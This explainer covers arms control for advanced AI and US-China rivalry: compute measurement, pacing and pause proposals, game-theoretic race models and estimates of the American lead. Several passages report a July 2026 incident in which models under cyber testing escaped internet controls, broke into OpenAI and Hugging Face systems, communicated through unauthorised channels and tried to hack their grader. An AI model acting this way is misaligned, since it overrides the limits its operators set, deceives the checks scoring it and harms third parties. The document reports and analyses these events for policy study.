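# Arms control for advanced AI and the rivalry between the United States and China

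## What would arms control for advanced AI limit, and why is it being discussed now?

Arms control for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means limits that rival states agree to place on the AI systems they build, hold or use, usually with a way to check that each side complies. The United States and China matter most because their companies train nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. During 2026 the idea spread from think tanks and campaign groups to the public statements of those companies' chief executives. By autumn the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

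### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier model, a developer connects tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The processing capacity these chips supply is called compute. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has described compute as the most important ingredient of a frontier model.

The chips are first used for pretraining. According to the news site UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), this is the slowest and most expensive stage. The model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. Software compares the prediction with the real fragment and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Trillions of repetitions give the model its general abilities.

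The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of fragments of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete in about 17 days. This matters for arms control because an inspector could count chips and the days they run, and so estimate the size of a training run that nobody can see from outside. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

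Later training makes the raw model useful. The developer supplies examples of good answers, then gives the model tasks such as programming problems. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and the company's engineers often use the new model before the public does.

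Many developers sell access to their models over the internet and keep the weights secret. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. A developer can also build a capable model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

A limit could apply at any of these points, but each would miss some risks. A ceiling on FLOP would catch the largest training runs but could miss a smaller model that gained its abilities through distillation. A ban on release would still let a company use a dangerous model internally. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. UA.News reported that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which will make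 up for part of the delay.

### What an agreement would have to contain

Arms control agreements that work have a limit, a way to check it and a response to a breach. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's sites. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile.

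There is still no agreement on what arms control for AI would limit. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an exchange for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anton Leicht pointed out that companies would first have to agree whether to measure capabilities, the allocation of compute, or how a developer divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. They would then need a way to judge compliance and a government willing to bind anyone who defects. Scott Singer added that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

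On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants to set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal is serious but still far from an agreement, because Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should lie, who would verify it and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it, as Diario TI noted in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The plan relies on companies agreeing among themselves and gives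 governments no specific role.

The term "AI agreement" often covers four kinds of commitment, which would bind governments in very different ways. A pause stops all training above a stated limit, such as a number of FLOP. Pacing lets training continue but slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A pause has the simpler rule because any training run above the limit breaks it, whereas inspectors of a pacing agreement would have to judge whether a permitted run had gone too far or too fast. But a pause also increases the incentive to cheat, because one hidden run could put the cheater ahead of rivals that had all paused.

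Rules on military use do not restrict AI development. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a state can honour that commitment while training models of any size. Talks require even less of states. A hotline, for example, lowers the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it commits nobody to build less. Talks can still prepare for limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

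### How the idea reached governments

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but no pause followed.

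Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the request made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so extra time would have taught researchers little about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind partly because of an event in July 2026.

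That month OpenAI was testing several models for skill at cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to one highly capable research model that it had never released. It also acknowledged that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Two independent research firms published their own reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The attack matters to the case for arms control because no one had ordered it. It was a small, real instance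 of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, at least for a time.

A week after OpenAI first disclosed the escape, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, Shengjia Zhao. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society may need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated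 AI development". By mid-September, nearly 1,400 people had signed.

The open letter asks for mechanisms that would make a later slowdown possible, and people could sign it without believing that the time for one had come, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported less precisely that the staff had urged Washington to slow development. The narrow request helps explain why senior scientists at rival companies signed the same letter, but their signatures are not evidence that they support a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and OpenAI placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future", as quoted by CNA in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

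In a September essay, Amodei moved the date forward for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the grader that scored them. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This forecast is his personal judgement, and the attack did little economic damage.

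The claim about acceleration has better support. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only one company and the kind of task on which progress is easiest to measure.

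Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic undertook to do this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping restrictions on chip exports. Amodei did not expect companies to take the steps strictly in order. He hoped the plan would allow an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he wrote. The Indian Express reported that, later in the essay,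 he said he thought a full global pause was unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote more bluntly that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on China. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If the answer is no, even a perfectly verified treaty with Beijing would not persuade Amodei to support a halt, and his dispute with those who want one is at least as much about the danger of the technology as about the rivalry.

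### Calls for a halt, and refusals to slow down

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that goes much further than pacing. The bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in force. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so, whereas most writers reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability.

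Some people in the industry backed the two lawmakers' bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Researchers have also criticised pacing on technical grounds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval would give official approval to reckless development, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The objection is strong against any limit defined by capability, including the Sanders–Casar ban, because a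 regulator has to recognise a forbidden system in order to block it. A ceiling on FLOP avoids that difficulty, but FLOP is only a rough measure of danger. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI instead doubted Anthropic's sincerity, pointing out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported contained none of what Amodei's essay recommends.

President Donald Trump sees no need to slow down. He answered the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's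 first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Beijing also refused. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September essay as fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Singer thought this reaction probably reflected the state of US-China relations more than a permanent position, and that it could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

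## Why would a global pause depend on China?

Chinese companies are the only close rivals of American companies at the frontier of AI. If American companies paused alone, Chinese companies would keep improving their models and catch up after some months. Chinese companies would then be building the most capable AI in the world, and the American pause would no longer hold it back. A US government that expects this and fears a Chinese lead will not pause for longer than the American lead lasts. The Chinese government would have the same reason to refuse a longer pause if its companies were ahead.

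Amodei accepts this reasoning. In the September essay, as summarised in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, since otherwise those projects could pull ahead. He also told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to forbid superintelligence, likewise wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that as long as one participant is committed to racing, the others feel unable to stop.

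Whether they are right depends on what each government prefers and on how quickly the follower would catch up.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose each government either slows its companies or lets them race. Each cell in the tables below shows the value of an outcome to the United States, then its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government most prefers to race while the other slows.

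| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing gives the better result in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2. Each would prefer the 3 it would get if both slowed.

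The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave to chase a hare. Applied to AI, it describes governments that each prefer joint restraint to any other outcome because they think a race would be dangerous even for the winner.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
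| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each country does best by matching what its rival does, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival to slow. If Washington thinks Beijing will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing is better when p is above one half. Fear of being left behind can make this threshold much higher. If slowing alone is worth −5 instead of 1, Washington needs to be more than 87.5% sure that Beijing will slow before it does so itself.

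A treaty would serve a different purpose in each game. In the stag hunt, both governments already want to comply, so inspectors only need to reassure each that the other is complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would not help, because a government that knows its rival has slowed has even more to gain by racing. The treaty must penalize cheating there. If inspectors would catch a hidden training run 60% of the time, and the other side could then impose a loss of 2, the expected loss would be 1.2. Racing alone would then be worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, less than the 3 for joint restraint. The governments would be in a stag hunt and could start to build trust. But if even one government has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will race in response.

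Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They started from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And whoever commanded the system would hold more power at home than democratic checks could contain. On these assumptions, an informed state should prefer joint restraint to a race.

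The argument works against anyone who holds both beliefs, but not against others. A government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and army gradually has no reason to seek a decisive advantage or to fear that a rival will gain one. A government that is confident it can control its AI systems will give little weight to the second danger, and some rulers would welcome the third.

### What makes a race dangerous

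In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

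When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each will settle on a safety level of µ/2e, up to the maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between them. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning, though by less when µ is larger, and winning is worth more when enmity is greater. The cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Each team keeps cutting until the gain no longer outweighs the added risk. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both stop at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

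If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and a larger lead lets it be more careful. Its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so two equally capable teams take no precautions. A team that leads by 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions when enmity is total and 60% when enmity is halved.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

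| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls when capability counts for more than recklessness (a higher µ) and when the teams are less hostile. In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or the rival's as well depends on enmity and µ. Under total enmity, also knowing the rival's capability raises risk or leaves it unchanged, because a leader who sees that the race is close drops precautions. Under milder enmity and a low µ, it lowers risk, because a leader who sees a comfortable gap can take more precautions.

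Teams in the model cannot make agreements, so information about a rival's progress can only help them race. The result is therefore not an argument against inspections under an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement depends on. The practical lesson is that inspectors should report whether a country is within the limit, and as little as possible about how close it is to its rival.

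In the model, a disaster is also never worse than the most hated rival's victory, so no team has reason to give up the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Its two states choose between pausing and racing, and a race won at normal safety standards carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, but the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be greater than 1, because losing control could destroy far more than victory would bring. The result also depends on the capability gap, on uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and on the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing.

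A simplified calculation with these quantities shows when a pause can hold. It assumes that two states are level, that W = 1, and that a state that races against a pausing rival is certain to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, a state that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15C. Breaking the pause is the better choice only if C is below about 2.3. If losing the contest still leaves a state with 0.3, the threshold drops to about 1.3. If losing is worth nothing but the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the threshold rises to 9. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of researchers whose answers varied widely. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban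 on superintelligence.

One game-theoretic analysis found four possible situations. Both states pause if each fears catastrophe enough. Both race if each fears the other's victory more, a case that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between these extremes are a stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to, and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage and when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence at all.

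American leaders talk as if W were 1, as the public policy scholar Aditya Sinha pointed out in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Sinha cited Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Sinha placed Amodei's plan in the lopsided case and concluded from the model that a greater fear of catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, would stop the laggard. That conclusion goes too far, because the model also includes the capability gap, and a laggard with fewer chips has less chance of overtaking.

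Beijing says it doubts American intentions. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. These public positions are poor evidence of what either government would accept in private, since both have reason to exaggerate. But they suggest that Washington sees something close to a prisoner's dilemma, and that Beijing lacks the trust it would need even in a stag hunt.

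### How much time could the leader gain alone?

Suppose the United States is L months ahead and both countries have been advancing at the same pace. American companies then slow to a fraction f of that pace, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − f months of progress each month, so the Chinese companies catch up after L/(1 − f) months. By then, the slowdown has delayed the American companies by (1 − f) × L/(1 − f) = L months, whatever f is.

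With a lead of six months the figures are:

| American pace | Months until China catches up | Months of progress made meanwhile | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt (f = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half the former pace (f = 0.5) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Nine-tenths of the former pace (f = 0.9) | 60 | 54 | 6 |

A more gradual slowdown spreads the six-month delay over a longer period but does not lengthen it, because the delay stops growing once the Chinese companies have caught up and set the pace.

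That assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. Chinese developers do learn from American models, partly through distillation, so they have less to copy when the Americans slow down. Let c be the share of the American slowdown that passes to China. The gap then closes at (1 − c)(1 − f) months per month, and the total delay rises to L/(1 − c). With L = 6, the delay is still six months if c = 0, but twelve months if c = 0.5.

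Amodei wanted "an extra year or two". With a six-month lead, the United States could slow down by one year on its own without falling behind only if this also delayed China by at least six months. A two-year slowdown would have to delay China by at least 18 months.

Nobody has measured c, the share of an American slowdown that would pass on to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a rough guide to it, an IFP estimate that America's advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation erases about half of it. The share of the lead that copying has erased so far may differ from c. If the two are equal, though, blocking distillation would not allow a longer delay, because a 6.5-month lead with c = 0.5 allows 13 months of delay, and so does a 13-month lead with no copying. The lead would widen, but the Chinese companies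 would slow down less when the Americans did.

ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reached a similar view by comparing the two countries' compute. He estimated that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China in total, and that a leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, might do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. On that estimate, the United States could use up part of its lead, then keep level with China while spending only a fraction of its compute on research. American companies would then be moving at little more than half their full speed, so each further month would add almost half a month of delay.

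Both arguments weaken the claim that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead, but they depend on conditions that could change. Parrack himself considered what would happen if China pooled its companies' compute or if export controls failed, and he warned that a spy who stole an American model's weights could erase much of the lead overnight. Even if those conditions hold, the United States would be matching whatever pace China chose. It could hold back its companies for perhaps a year, or run somewhat below full speed for longer, but a pause that keeps the whole world below a fixed limit would still require China's cooperation.

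### Is the race partly a story?

Some critics deny that the United States and China are in much of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge has called the race a dangerous fiction. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, yet the strong version of the claim that the two countries are racing comes almost entirely from the West. On this view, the real race is between companies based mainly in the United States, and talk of China helps to justify policies that favour them.

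There is evidence for the political part of this claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country is "in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and traces how members of both parties came to judge AI rules by their effect on that contest. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo named OpenAI and Anthropic among those pressing for controls on China. He recalled that Amodei himself had warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo called the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the story of an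 arms race takes hold.

The evidence about China is more mixed than the word "fiction" implies. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, said he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models if he held back. He also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His rivals include other Chinese companies, and he does not speak for the Chinese government, but he clearly feels the pressure that critics attribute to Western storytelling.

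More importantly, the delay calculation does not depend on motive. A Chinese company that improves its models only to win customers would catch up with a paused American company just as fast as one racing for world power would. The critics' point does affect the payoffs, because a stag hunt is more plausible and a treaty easier to reach if Beijing is not seeking dominance. Bauschard adds a reason to doubt that the winner would take everything. A country can lead in models and lag in robotics, factories, energy or its army's use of AI, and a small lead on a leaderboard may disappear with the next release. If American leaders accepted that, W would fall, and so would the fear that makes them reject a pause.

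### Could the leader slow first and hope that others follow?

In a stag hunt, a government that slows first gives its rival evidence of good faith. Amodei relies on a commercial version of this idea, which he calls a "race to the top". He wrote that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He conceded that this approach works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

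Anthropic's latest move is modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. American competitors may copy this to attract staff or customers. The Chinese government doesn't have that incentive, and it has no easy way to confirm that Anthropic waited.

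Governments have taken the first step in arms control before, with mixed results. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in early 1987. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev responded within days with similar cuts. By then the rivalry was ending and both men wanted fewer weapons.

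Today's signals are harder to read, because Amodei has asked Washington to slow American companies and tighten controls on China at the same time. Chinese officials could see this as the leading country trying to secure its position. A clearer signal would require a sacrifice from the United States that Beijing could see, such as a two-month halt at data centres open to foreign inspectors. If the United States had a six-month lead, it would still be four months ahead if China did not respond. The halt would also show how much Chinese progress slows when American progress does, and so give the first direct measurement of c.

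### Could threats replace consent?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back. The three men thought the great powers were already largely in this position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

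Deterrence by threat appeals to governments that don't trust each other, but it works only if both sides know what would trigger the threat. The trigger is harder to identify for AI than for a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, because a model becomes more capable gradually, inside a data centre that looks the same from outside. The two governments would therefore need most of what a treaty requires: an agreement, at least a tacit one, on a forbidden level of capability, and close enough monitoring for each to detect when the other is approaching it.

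Katzke and Futerman had described much the same incentive as a cause of war a few months earlier. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would need to strike before the system was finished, and might persuade itself that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. They noted that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not rule out a cyberattack or a conventional attack. Triolo worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American-designed chips. He wrote in The Cairo Review that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

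Suppose that mutual sabotage lowers each side's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 2 to 0 when both race. If China races, the United States now does better by slowing, which gives it 1. But if China slows, racing is still the best choice for the United States. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side gains by convincing the other that it will never slow down, which is a poor basis for safety. Accidents add to the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so without orders, and a government hit by such an attack during a crisis could easily mistake it for sabotage.

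Deterrence could still support an existing agreement, since each side would have reason to expect consequences if it cheated. If deterrence replaced an agreement, both countries would have to guess when the other might strike.

### Why other countries matter less now, and may matter more later

No third country has companies that could quickly take over frontier development if the American and Chinese ones stopped. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure that 74% of the world's compute is in the United States, and argues that countries outside the contest may have to live with rules the two powers make. Sinha, who ranks India third, complains on its behalf that every tool for slowing China also slows everyone else.

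A few countries already have influence as suppliers. Taiwan makes the chips, and Washington drew Japan and the Netherlands into its controls on chipmaking equipment, though both were unwilling, according to The Cairo Review. These countries could help enforce a pause or undermine it, but none of them could currently build a leading model alone.

A pause of a few months could begin with Washington and Beijing alone, but one meant to last for years would need either more signatories or control over the supply of chips to everyone else. The delay formula applies to every country outside the agreement, so one that is two years behind will reach the frozen frontier after two years at its current pace. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2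 × 10²⁴ after four years, which far more countries and companies could afford. Open-weight models would give them a head start. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ and e both at 1 and no team knowing its own or any other team's capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

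## How far ahead is the United States?

A larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer without an agreement. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months. They differ in which tests they rely on and how they convert a difference in scores into time.

### How test scores become months

An analyst can measure the American lead by finding when an American model first reached the score of today's best Chinese model and counting the months since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, repeats this calculation for every day since 2023 on which it has scores for both countries. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number, and treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

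At the end of 2025 the best Chinese score was about 145.3, shared by two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The first American model to score clearly higher was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.8, so the lead was about eight and a half months. But every score on the index is an estimate, and the plausible range for one of the Qwen3 models runs from 141.9 to 148.4. At the bottom of that range, the lead would have been just over nine months, because a Google model had passed that level in March. At the top, it would have been just under five months, because the first clearly better American model was GPT-5, released in August.

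The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows each day until a better Chinese model appears and can then shrink by months at once. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four months to the 14 that Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4.

Epoch AI reported a shorter gap in May 2026, but it was between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. The best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That comparison ignores nationality, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The average difference was 8 points, or about seven months of ordinary progress, since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right, because closed models had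 improved unusually fast in the four months since they passed the level that open models had now reached. A lead in months measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and the follower may need longer than that to reach today's frontier.

### What government testers found

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates both each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pupils' answers. Here, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI's software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning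 and mathematics.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

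The size of the gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
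| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

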